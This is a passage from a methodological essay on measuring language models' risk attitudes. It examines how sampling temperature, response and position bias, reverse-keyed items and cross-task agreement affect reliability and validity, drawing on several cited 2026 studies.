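where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the rule uses the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the leading token, and higher ones spread it more evenly. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

### One gamble, four models

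Suppose a model must answer with one letter, for the gamble or the sure amount, and gives every other token a negligible probability. Only the difference between the two scores then matters. Call it *d*, the log-odds of the gamble at T = 1. The probability of gambling is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Four hypothetical models have *d* equal to −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first two lean towards the sure amount and the other two towards the gamble. The table gives the share of runs in which each would gamble, and the intraclass correlation for one run and for an average of 30 runs.

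| T | d = −1 | d = −0.5 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | One run | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a gamble scores 1 and a sure choice 0, the average across the four models is 0.5 at every temperature, so the total variance of single answers is always 0.25. At T = 1, the variance between the models' gamble shares is 0.034 (treating the four models as the whole panel), so the reliability of a single answer is 0.034 / 0.25 = 0.14. The last column is calculated from this reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula.

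The models are the same in every row, so two laboratories could give them the same gamble at different temperatures and correctly report reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.85. It takes about 35 runs at T = 1, or 140 at T = 2, to match the reliability of one run at T = 0.2. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports both the temperature and the number of runs. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of how reliably models classify users, shows why the number of runs matters. One class of scores was much less reliable in single runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash than of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but averages of four runs were about equally reliable for the two models.

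Low reliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with other measures. The maximum correlation for a single-run score is about 0.37 at T = 1 and 0.92 at T = 0.2. A researcher who compared two risk tasks using one run of each at T = 1 could easily conclude that the tasks measure different things.

Other sampling settings have similar effects. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 at T = 1, the model with *d* = 1 would gamble every time, because the gamble alone has a probability of 0.73.

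### What perfect agreement leaves out

At T = 0, the reliability in the example is 1 because the setting removes the randomness from sampling. It would still be 1 even if the two leanings towards the gamble were 0.01 and 10. Meyer and colleagues ran their 56 models at this setting, so agreement between reruns of their items would be weak evidence of a stable trait.

The strength of a model's preference affects whether a change in the prompt alters its choice. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), Sun and Zhang imagine a model choosing between two brands of nappies after one cuts its price. If the probability of choosing that brand rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a model that always picks the likelier token switches brands. A rise from 0.01 to 0.49 is a much larger shift in preference, but it leaves the choice unchanged.

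Changes in wording can have the same effect on a risk test. Suppose that listing the gamble first adds 0.75 to *d* in all four models. At T = 0, the model with *d* = −0.5 switches from never gambling to always gambling, and the other three don't change. At T = 1, the same model's share rises from 0.38 to 0.56, and the other models' shares rise too, so the researcher can see that the order affects every model.

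Temperature affects a price list less than a single gamble. If the log-odds of taking a sure amount *x* are a + bx, dividing them by *T* makes the curve steeper or flatter, but it still crosses one half at −a/b. The certainty equivalent of a model that answers immediately should therefore be the same at every temperature. Some randomness can improve the estimate. If the sure amounts rise in one-token steps, models with certainty equivalents of 9.1 and 9.9 tokens get the same estimate at T = 0, because both first accept the sure amount at 10. At T = 1, with *b* equal to 2, the first accepts a sure 9 in 45 percent of runs and the second in 14 percent, so a fitted curve can distinguish them.

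### The same setting in different models

Setting T = 1 for every model does not equalise the noise. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models choices between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and required a one-letter answer. They also proved that the sampling rule is equivalent to the random utility model, a standard economic model in which the chooser adds a random shock to the value of each option and takes the highest total. The logits correspond to the values, and temperature corresponds to the size of the shocks.

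Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio at V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in percent, R is μ² plus the squared standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. Another parameter, κ, measures how far one unit of V moves the logits. All twelve models came out risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Among the open-weight models, κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4, nearly a fortyfold difference.

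Consider one of their menus, where portfolio A returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and portfolio B returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. Ignoring any preference for a particular letter, the fitted values imply that at T = 1 Gemma 4 picks B more than 99.9 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) about 53 percent. Both prefer B, but reruns would make Gemma look almost perfectly consistent and Llama nearly random. Llama would need a temperature of about 0.016 to match Gemma. Sampled choices alone identify only the ratio κ/T, so low reliability may come from weak preferences or a high temperature.

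### Reading the probabilities directly

A researcher who can see the token probabilities doesn't need to sample. If the model answers immediately with one letter, a single reading of the probabilities gives *d*. Kocielnik and colleagues scored their card and balloon tasks this way. If the model writes a few words first, the researcher has to find the token that settles the choice, such as the "P" in "I would choose Pampers", and read the probabilities there.

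Sun and Zhang compared sampled choices with the probability at the deciding token by asking GPT-4o to choose between Pampers, Huggies and neither at 16 prices, with 1,000 runs per price at T = 1. The sampled choice had an average variance of 0.1109 across runs, and the token probability had a variance of 0.0046, so sampling would need about 24 times as many runs for the same precision. The token probability still varied because the words before the deciding token differed from run to run. With the newer GPT-5.2, sampling would need about six times as many runs to estimate price sensitivity with the same precision. Sun and Zhang also prove that the two methods converge on the same average if sampling follows the model's own probabilities, as it does at T = 1 without truncation. Questionnaire data in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*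 (Contreras, 2026) fit this result. For the seven models that exposed probabilities, averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 with probability-weighted scores.

Option probabilities read from the logits of an immediate answer are almost identical on every run, so their rerun reliability is close to 1 by construction, as at T = 0. Unlike a T = 0 answer, they preserve the strength of the preference. The prompt still influences them because it affects the logits. For example, Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Their index is 1 if both letters are equally likely and 0 if one letter has all the probability. Gemma 4 scored 0.000, and the best of the twelve models, Llama 3.1 (8B), scored 0.836.

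Even Llama's score of 0.836 is partly due to its small κ. The score corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 0.33, which on Llama's own scale is worth roughly eight percentage points of expected return, so its preference for a letter is not negligible. Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster cancel the letter preference by averaging each menu with a version that swaps the labels, and a researcher who reads probabilities needs this precaution as much as one who samples.

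### Studies that varied the temperature

Temperature has its largest effects on the spread of individual answers. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three open-weight models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The models answered immediately with one letter, 40 times for each of 216 versions of the prompt. Foster counted the versions in which at least 95 percent of the answers agreed. For Qwen3.8 the count fell from 122 at T = 0.25 to 2 at T = 1.25. For Gemma 4 it fell only from 201 at T = 0.25 to 152 at T = 1.5. Much larger gaps between Gemma's logits than between Qwen's would produce this kind of difference.

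The share of answers in which Gemma 4 chose the first option fell only from 79.0 to 77.7 percent over the same range, so raising the temperature evidently does not remove an order effect. Very high settings also produce invalid answers. At T = 2, only 87 percent of Gemma's answers were valid, and Foster dropped that setting.

Temperature affects averages and rankings much less than it affects the reliability of a single answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured the preferences of Llama 3.3 (70B) between 15 countries and compared the rankings at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8 with the ranking at T = 1. The rank correlations were at least 0.976, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the average preferences fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, and for GPT-4o the number of samples mattered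 more than temperature. These results are not very surprising, because temperature mostly stretches or compresses the differences between options, which has little effect on correlations and rankings. Both can therefore stay nearly the same while the reliability of a single answer changes a lot.

Average accuracy can be similarly steady. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to physics questions at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.8, with five runs at each of the two higher settings. Without a solution to consult, the model's average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 as a fraction of the marks.

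Correlations between scores can be more sensitive to temperature. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They used 40 people for each of six pairs of questionnaires and compared the resulting correlations with those in human data. Raising the temperature by 0.2 increased the average error in all three models, and raising it by 0.4 increased the error further. For Llama 3.1 (70B), the error went from 0.254 to 0.334 and then 0.363. Extra noise in the scores may be part of the reason, since noise weakens correlations.

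The effect of temperature on risk tasks has received little attention. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a gambling study of GPT-4.1, leaves systematic variation of temperature to later work. The nearest experiment is in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated laboratory studies of business decisions at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0. These studies included Schweitzer and Cachon's ordering task, in which people decide how much stock to buy before they know the demand. High temperatures often produced unusable answers, but in another of the simulated studies they brought the statistical conclusions into line with the human ones. The aim was to imitate people, so these results don't establish how reliably a model's own risk attitude can be measured.

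Testing models on a price list at several temperatures would provide much of the missing evidence. For models that answer immediately, the certainty equivalent should in theory stay constant as the temperature T changes, and the slope of the fitted curve should be proportional to 1/T. A change in the certainty equivalent would be a reason to suspect invalid answers, truncated sampling or a poorly fitting curve.

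### Why zero does not guarantee identical answers

A model may give different outputs for the same prompt even at T = 0. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the composition of a batch can change this order. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and the other requests in the batch can influence which parts. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* cites batching and this routing as reasons to measure repeatability at T = 0 instead of assuming it.

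Such differences are too small to affect a choice with a log-odds gap of 0.5, but they can reverse a near tie. A reversal is more likely in a long answer. If each of 2,000 tokens has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between two runs, the chance that at least one changes is about 86 percent, and every token after it may be different. According to a study that Messing (2026) cites in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accuracy at T = 0 varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

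### When the model reasons first

The formula with *d* describes a model that answers at once. A model that reasons at length draws hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, and temperature affects each draw. The reasoning usually determines the choice, so the final letter is nearly certain by the time the model reaches it. Suppose 70 percent of a model's reasoning at T = 1 ends in favour of the gamble. Doubling the temperature hardly affects the last step, but it changes which arguments the model writes, so nobody can calculate the new percentage from the original 70 percent.

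Reading the probability of the final letter is then little better than recording the choice. Sun and Zhang prove that their method has no advantage when that probability is always 0 or 1. A single run at T = 0 is no substitute because, as Messing notes, it can lock in early reasoning steps that do not represent the model's wider range of answers.

Foster measured how often two runs of the same prompt agreed at T = 1. When Qwen3.8 played the matching role and one prize was four times the base amount, its runs agreed 60 percent of the time with immediate answers and 99 percent with reasoning. For Gemma 4 in the other role, reasoning lowered agreement from 83 to 73 percent. When the prizes gave Gemma no reason to prefer either option, it chose the first one in all 1,440 of its reasoned answers, so its reruns agreed perfectly even at T = 1 because of a habit unrelated to the payoffs.

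Temperature still matters for reasoning models. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) had a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same 100 samples of agent behaviour twice at each of three temperatures (0, 0.7 and 1). All three measures of agreement between the two rounds fell as the temperature rose.

### Measurement error or part of the respondent

Lin describes the variation that temperature adds as "measurement irrelevant". The random utility model gives this view its best support. The prompt and the parameters determine the logits, while the operator sets the temperature, which only scales the noise and doesn't alter anything the model learned. Buchanan and Foster estimate β from sampled choices by dividing one slope by another, so the temperature cancels out. If a model's risk aversion is the same at every temperature, it makes sense to treat the scatter around it as error and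 average it away.

On the other view, the system that acts is the model together with its sampling rule. At T = 1, the cautious model with *d* = −1 gambles in 27 percent of runs. A client whose savings depend on one such decision gets only one run, and an average over 30 runs won't make up for a bad result. Lin acknowledges that the most reliable setting may be the least representative of ordinary use. Messing treats temperature as a fixed condition, like a dose, rather than a random source of error.

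There is also a statistical argument for keeping the randomness. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) built artificial respondents to imitate human questionnaire data. They sampled each answer instead of taking the most likely one, because sampling supplies the item-specific variation found in human data. This is a good reason to sample when simulating a population, but it has little bearing on the risk attitude of one model.

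How to treat temperature depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about a model version, temperature is a nuisance variable, and the researcher should estimate *d* or the certainty equivalent in a way that does not depend on it. For a claim about a deployed product, temperature is a condition of use, like the system prompt, so the researcher should test at the product's setting. Neither kind of claim justifies lowering the temperature for the test and then citing the high reliability as evidence of a trait.

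On either view, comparing models at their default settings requires care because the defaults can differ. Lee and Wang ran Gemma 4 at its default temperature of 1.0, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.8 at 0.8. Two models with the same *d* of 1 would gamble in 73 percent of runs at 1.0 and 78 percent at 0.8. The products would behave differently even though the models' preferences were the same.

### Whether users can still set it

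Researchers cannot set the sampling temperature on some frontier models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings removed in Claude Opus 4.7. It gives the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5 and adds that it silently ignores any value a user sends. A researcher who tried to vary the temperature on Sonnet 5 through this service would get the same distribution of answers each time, and could mistake that for evidence that the model is remarkably stable.

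Foster had to run Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default temperature because the interface doesn't accept a temperature setting. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still does, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests that set a non-default value. Foster set T = 1 for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but this doesn't show which other values they allow. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has full control over the temperature.

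Token probabilities are not a dependable alternative, because only 7 of the 25 models Contreras tested exposed them. If a closed model offers neither token probabilities nor control over temperature, a researcher can only run the prompt many times at the provider's setting and report the result as a property of the model as served. The provider could later change that setting without notice, which might raise or lower single-run reliability even though the model's parameters stayed the same.

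## Internal consistency, and why a high value can mislead

Internal consistency concerns how the items within a single administration of a test relate to each other, whereas reruns and rewordings compare one administration with another. The items of a risk questionnaire are consistent if models that score high on one item also tend to score high on the others.

The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a test has *k* items, and *r* is the average correlation between two items across respondents, then

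alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula for alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula with items in place of runs, so alpha rises with the number of items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.10 give an alpha of 0.53, and thirty such items give 0.77. Before calculating alpha, researchers flip the scores of reverse-keyed items, on which agreeing indicates less of the trait, so a 2 on a five-point scale becomes a 4.

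### Models that always pick the same letter

Suppose a risk test has ten choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and option B is always the gamble. A model that picks B whatever the options are will look consistently risk-seeking, and one that always picks A will look consistently risk-averse. If a panel consists of some of each, every pair of items correlates at 1 and alpha is 1, although no choice depended on a payoff.

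Now suppose that A is the gamble in five of the ten choices. Every model gambles exactly five times, so all total scores are the same. Two items correlate at 1 if the gamble has the same letter in both, and at −1 if it does not. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 have matching letters and 25 do not, so the average correlation is −0.11 and the denominator of alpha is zero.

A high alpha is therefore weak evidence of validity unless the test is balanced, but researchers use it as supporting evidence. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models true-or-false statements from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. Alphas were mostly around 0.8, similar to those for people, and the researchers took this as further support for using the test on language models. They excluded a model that answered "true" 96 percent of the time, but such a check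 can miss a milder tendency to answer "true". The models also answered in the roles of many different characters, so the alphas may largely show that a character description shifts related answers together.

Alpha can also be too high. *Plausible but Not Valid* lowers a model's score when its alpha is above or below the human value, because overly uniform answers can push alpha above that value.

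### Separating the trait from the bias

In the measurement model of Meyer and colleagues, the response of model *i* to item *j* is

x_ij = m + s_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the trait, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is the noise. The sign s_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The equation also applies to choices. If picking B usually means gambling, an item on which B is the sure amount is reverse-keyed.

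Take a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. A model with a trait value of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed items. A model with a trait value of 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both. Forward-keyed items alone would give the two models the same score. If *F* and *R* are a model's average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any flipping, then the estimates are

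trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

The same two averages show whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences between models. With enough items, the noise mostly averages out, which leaves F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. A higher bias raises both averages, while a higher trait value raises *F* and lowers *R*. Their covariance across models is therefore

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

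If trait and bias are unrelated, *F* and *R* each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ between them:

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

Rearranging gives the share of the systematic differences between models that comes from bias:

bias share = Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that all these differences come from the trait, and +1 means that they all come from bias.

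### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues first applied this test to a 300-item personality inventory in which 40 to 60 percent of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. They compared the 56 models with 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation across models was +0.68, so the bias share was (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84 percent. Across people, the correlation was −0.82, which gives a bias share of 9 percent. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variance between people.

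Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the bias share would still be about 78 to 87 percent.

A large bias share could arise even if models had dispositions, since models with the same trait value would differ only in bias. But the estimated trait values cluster near the midpoint of the scale, as one would expect if the items' content had little effect on the answers. A strong disposition shared by all the models would put the estimates away from the midpoint.

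Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias is not simply acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, and training models to be agreeable does not fully explain it. They also found that each model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of test. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for the size of acquiescence in human surveys.

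### How reverse keying changes consistency

The measurement model predicts how consistency should depend on the keying. After the scores of reverse-keyed items have been flipped, differences in the trait raise the correlation between every pair of items. Differences in bias raise it for two items keyed in the same direction and lower it for two items keyed in opposite directions. Let *t* and *c* be the shares of each item's variance that come from trait and bias, and let *p* be the proportion of reverse-keyed items. In a long test, the average correlation is then approximately

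r = t + c(1 − 2p)²

The table applies this to three hypothetical panels in which trait and bias together account for 60 percent of each item's variance.

| Source of the 60 percent | No items reversed | 10% reversed | 25% reversed | 50% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half trait, half bias | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Bias only | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 |

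The three panels are indistinguishable when no items are reversed. Reversing half the items cancels the bias, so only the trait contributes to the average correlation.

Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments, one for each of the five personality traits and 24 for risk. The models' results resemble the bottom row. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across all 29, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average inter-item correlation.

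The corresponding figure for people was −0.41. People answered less consistently than the models on forward-keyed instruments, but clearly more consistently on balanced ones.

Language models can misread negations, which reverse-keyed items often contain, but this does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers dropped the negated reverse-keyed items from the personality inventory, the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages hardly changed. They also tried ten ways of giving the tests, including showing earlier items and reading token probabilities, and the correlation between reverse keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

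### How far the result extends to risk attitudes

On the instruments that allowed a comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.51 for risk and 0.30 for personality. The average was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

The evidence that response bias dominates is much stronger for questionnaires than for gambles. Of the nine instruments behind the risk figure, seven are parts of questionnaires on impulsiveness and sensation seeking, and only two are sets of gambles. The full set of 24 risk instruments includes only three behavioural tasks. In one of the two sets of gambles, the position of the risky option also depends on whether the gambles involve gains or losses. People often avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. A model with the same tendency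 could pick the same letter throughout, and its real risk attitude would register as response bias in the analysis.

The panel also limits what the study can show about current frontier models. Of the 56 models, 46 are open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models had slightly less bias on the personality inventory, but the relationship was not significant for any trait. The other ten, which are too few for the usual statistical tests, are proprietary models that the researchers tested in April and May 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2.

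Comparing the proprietary models with the average person may also make them look worse than they are. Opposite biases cancel when averaged over people, so the average is less biased than a typical individual. On the personality inventory, the proprietary models were about as biased as the median individual for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased for openness and extraversion.

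The measurement model leaves out some response habits. For example, it has no term for a preference for the middle of the scale, so a language model that answers 3 to every item counts as unbiased, with an average trait value.

Human questionnaires may be a poor way to test language models. An item such as "I like to go to parties" gives a model little basis for an answer, so its preference for one end of the scale can determine the answer. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the tests or the models are at fault. *Machine individuality* (2026) provides some evidence that the tests are part of the problem. It analysed models' ratings of words on 14 qualities, including morality and emotional tone. After it separated out the ratings that models share and each model's directional bias, between 4.8 and 34.0 percent of the variance was specific to particular models and words. Models can evidently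 differ in how they respond to content, although word ratings do not measure risk attitudes.

### Why some frontier models show almost no order effect

These results seem to conflict with those of Mikaelson and colleagues, who found that swapping the options made no difference to three of four frontier models. The newer models may be less biased. The studies also differ in how clearly the content favours one answer and whether the models reason before answering, and other experiments suggest that both matter.

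An option's position affects a model's choice most when the two options are almost equally good. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of pairs in which a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent of pairs that were about equally good according to the model's estimated preferences.

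The token gamble gives a model that calculates expected value few close choices, because all eleven sure amounts except 10 tokens differ from the gamble's average payoff by at least one token. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at about 9.5 when the order changed, so both models seem to have accepted the sure 10 in either position. Their lack of an order effect is therefore probably real for this task, but order may affect them more on a questionnaire item with no calculable answer.

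The frontier models in the token experiment used their default reasoning settings, while the proprietary models tested by Meyer and colleagues completed the risk instruments without reasoning. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between lotteries and found that order had almost no effect on reasoning models but a strong effect on conversational ones. By comparing related open models, they traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. All the choices derive from three pairs of lotteries, so the exact size of the difference may not generalise.

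Asking a model to reason before choosing does not replace that training. When Buchanan and Foster tried this with four small models, the influence of position increased in all of them, even relative to the weight of expected returns. In one model, the effect of position also changed direction.

Reasoning does not always remove an order effect when the incentives are weak. In one version of Foster's matching-pennies game, one prize was twice the base amount. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8 chose the option that could win this prize. It did so at least 97.5 percent of the time when that option came first and at most 2.5 percent of the time when it came second. When the prize was four or eight times the base amount, the model chose that option almost every time in either position. A researcher who tested only the larger prizes would have found no order effect.

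Order effects persist in newer systems. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found them in Llama 3.3 (70B), GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they were weaker than in smaller models. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a decision model called Jev to choose between a programme that removed one risk completely and one that reduced overall risk by more. Jev chose the larger reduction 99.6 percent of the time when the zero-risk programme was listed first, but 65.6 percent when the larger reduction was listed first.

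Researchers could reconcile the findings directly by giving current frontier models a balanced set of risk tests, with reasoning on and off. The set should include gambles close to each model's own certainty equivalent, where position bias is most likely to show. If the bias vanished only with reasoning on, the testing method would explain much of the conflict. If it vanished for gambles but remained for questionnaires, the items would be the more likely cause.

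### Balancing a test and recomputing alpha

In a choice task, the risky option should come first in half of the items. Its label should be balanced separately, because if the first option is always called A, swapping the options cannot distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over which preference is stronger and concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns only text. Foster's experiment controls for both preferences by giving an option six different letters and listing it first and second with each.

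When token probabilities are available, a mirrored pair of prompts separates preference from bias directly. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are 1.4 when A is the gamble and 0.6 when A is the sure amount. Half the difference, 0.4, is the preference for the gamble. Half the sum, 1.0, is the combined bias toward the letter A and its position. Despite its mild preference for the gamble, this model would usually pick A in both versions, and always at a temperature of zero.

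Agreement should indicate more risk-taking on half of a questionnaire's items and less on the other half. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the response scale on every item did not solve the problem, because agreement still indicates the same thing on every item of a forward-keyed test. They suggest reversing the scale on only half of the items, which would avoid writing new ones, but they have not tested this.

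The researcher can then flip the scores where necessary and recalculate the average correlation and alpha. If alpha falls from 0.90 on the original test to near zero on the balanced one, response bias produced most of the original consistency. If alpha was low on both tests, the models may differ very little in the trait. If alpha stays high after balancing, the items share something besides their format. This could be a risk attitude or a tendency to give the socially desirable answer, which balancing doesn't remove because it depends on the content of the items.

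## Whether different risk tasks agree about the same model

A risk score can stay stable when the test is rerun, the questions are reworded and the answer options are balanced, yet still depend on the task used to measure it. A company that chooses a model because it turned down token gambles assumes the model will be just as cautious when it approves loans or orders stock. The evidence for that assumption is convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same property agree.

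Two risk tasks can agree about a set of models in rank, direction or amount. They agree in rank if the models that are more cautious on one task are also more cautious on the other, and in direction if both put a given model on the same side of risk neutrality. Agreement in amount is more demanding, because a model's result on one task has to predict its actual choice in the other. Tasks can agree in one way but not another. For example, if every model is risk-averse with lotteries and risk-seeking with cards, the two tasks disagree in direction about every model but may still rank the models identically.

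### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error in either task lowers the correlation between them. If *r* is the observed correlation, the standard estimate of the correlation between the true scores is

corrected r = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation between two tasks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two risk tasks, each run once per model, have reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 and a correlation of 0.20, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.40 × 0.50), or about 0.45. The tasks therefore agree better than the raw correlation indicates.

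Correcting the correlation between two tasks for unreliability gives different results depending on which reliability coefficient is used. A coefficient from reruns of one prompt corrects only for chance variation between runs. If wording also shifts the scores, the researcher needs a parallel-forms coefficient, which is usually lower and so produces a larger correction. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tasks are unrelated. If a habit of picking option A raises the risk score on both tasks, it also raises the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies agreement that has nothing to do with risk. The margin of error grows in the same proportion as the correlation, so the correction can't make up for having too few models.

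### How well the tasks agree in people

Behavioural risk tasks agree poorly even when people take them. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 people each completed six such tasks in a single morning, with real money at stake. The tasks included a balloon task, a version of the Columbia Card Task and several kinds of lottery. The share who took more risk than someone maximising expected value would ranged from zero on the balloon task to 79 percent on the card task. Only 13 percent fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with the 9 percent expected if their scores were shuffled at random.

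The ranks agreed only slightly better. The 15 correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34 and averaged 0.16. The researchers then fitted cumulative prospect theory, which gives each person separate parameters for sensitivity to payoffs, distortion of probabilities and dislike of losses. Those parameters agreed even less across tasks than the raw scores did. The researchers concluded that people partly construct their preferences while answering, and that the task's design influences the result. The meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, the source of the human retest figures, also found low agreement between measures.

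A common reply is that the tasks are noisy. The economists Paolo Crosetto and Antonio Filippin used simulations to show that the mechanics of the tasks alone produce some of the disagreement. Correcting for measurement error with Bagaïni and colleagues' average reliability for behavioural tasks, 0.25, raises the average correlation from 0.16 to 0.64, which would be fairly good agreement. But 0.25 is probably too low for this experiment, because two tasks with that reliability should not correlate above 0.25, and two of the lottery tasks correlated at 0.34. The researchers also made their own corrections for measurement error, skill with numbers and learning during the balloon task, and the results hardly changed. Measurement error therefore explains part of the disagreement, but how much is still disputed.

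### Drones, patients and portfolios

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* provides the most favourable evidence for a general risk attitude in language models. It separates how dangerous a model rates a situation from what the model then does. This matters because a model that misjudges a danger may act the same way as one that accepts it, and only accepting the danger shows a risk attitude.

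In the drone task, the model steers across a grid with walls and a hidden wind. In the triage task, it follows a simulated patient's vital signs and assigns one of five levels of urgency. In the investment task, it reads the price histories of three assets with low, medium and high volatility and divides its money among them. The model also rates the danger from 0 to 100 in every trial. The researchers sort the decisions into five categories, from cautious (1) to bold (5), and fit a curve of the expected category against the danger rating. They use the curve's average height over the whole rating scale as the measure of the model's risk attitude.

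Most models behaved consistently within a task. When their danger ratings were similar, they made their most common decision in 66 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the model and the task. The lowest figure belonged to Grok 4 in triage. Across tasks, the models ranked as follows, with 1 for the most cautious:

| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
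| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Five of the models have the same order in every task. Grok 4 is the boldest drone pilot and the most cautious model in the other two tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, which is 1 when all the tasks give the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With *m* tasks and *n* models,

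W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total. The paper reports W = 1.00 (p = 0.017), but only after excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the average total is 10.5 and *S* is 97.5, so *W* is 0.62. The usual approximation then gives a p-value of about 0.10. The average rank correlation between two tasks is 0.43.

The researchers excluded Grok 4 because its ranks disagreed across tasks, so the p-value of 0.017 overstates the evidence. The agreement among the other five models is still hard to attribute to chance. If the three rankings were random and unrelated, the chance of any five of the six models appearing in the same order in all three would be at most 1 in 2,400. Relative caution carried over between tasks for five models and reversed for one, and someone who has tested a new model on only one task cannot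 know which group it belongs to.

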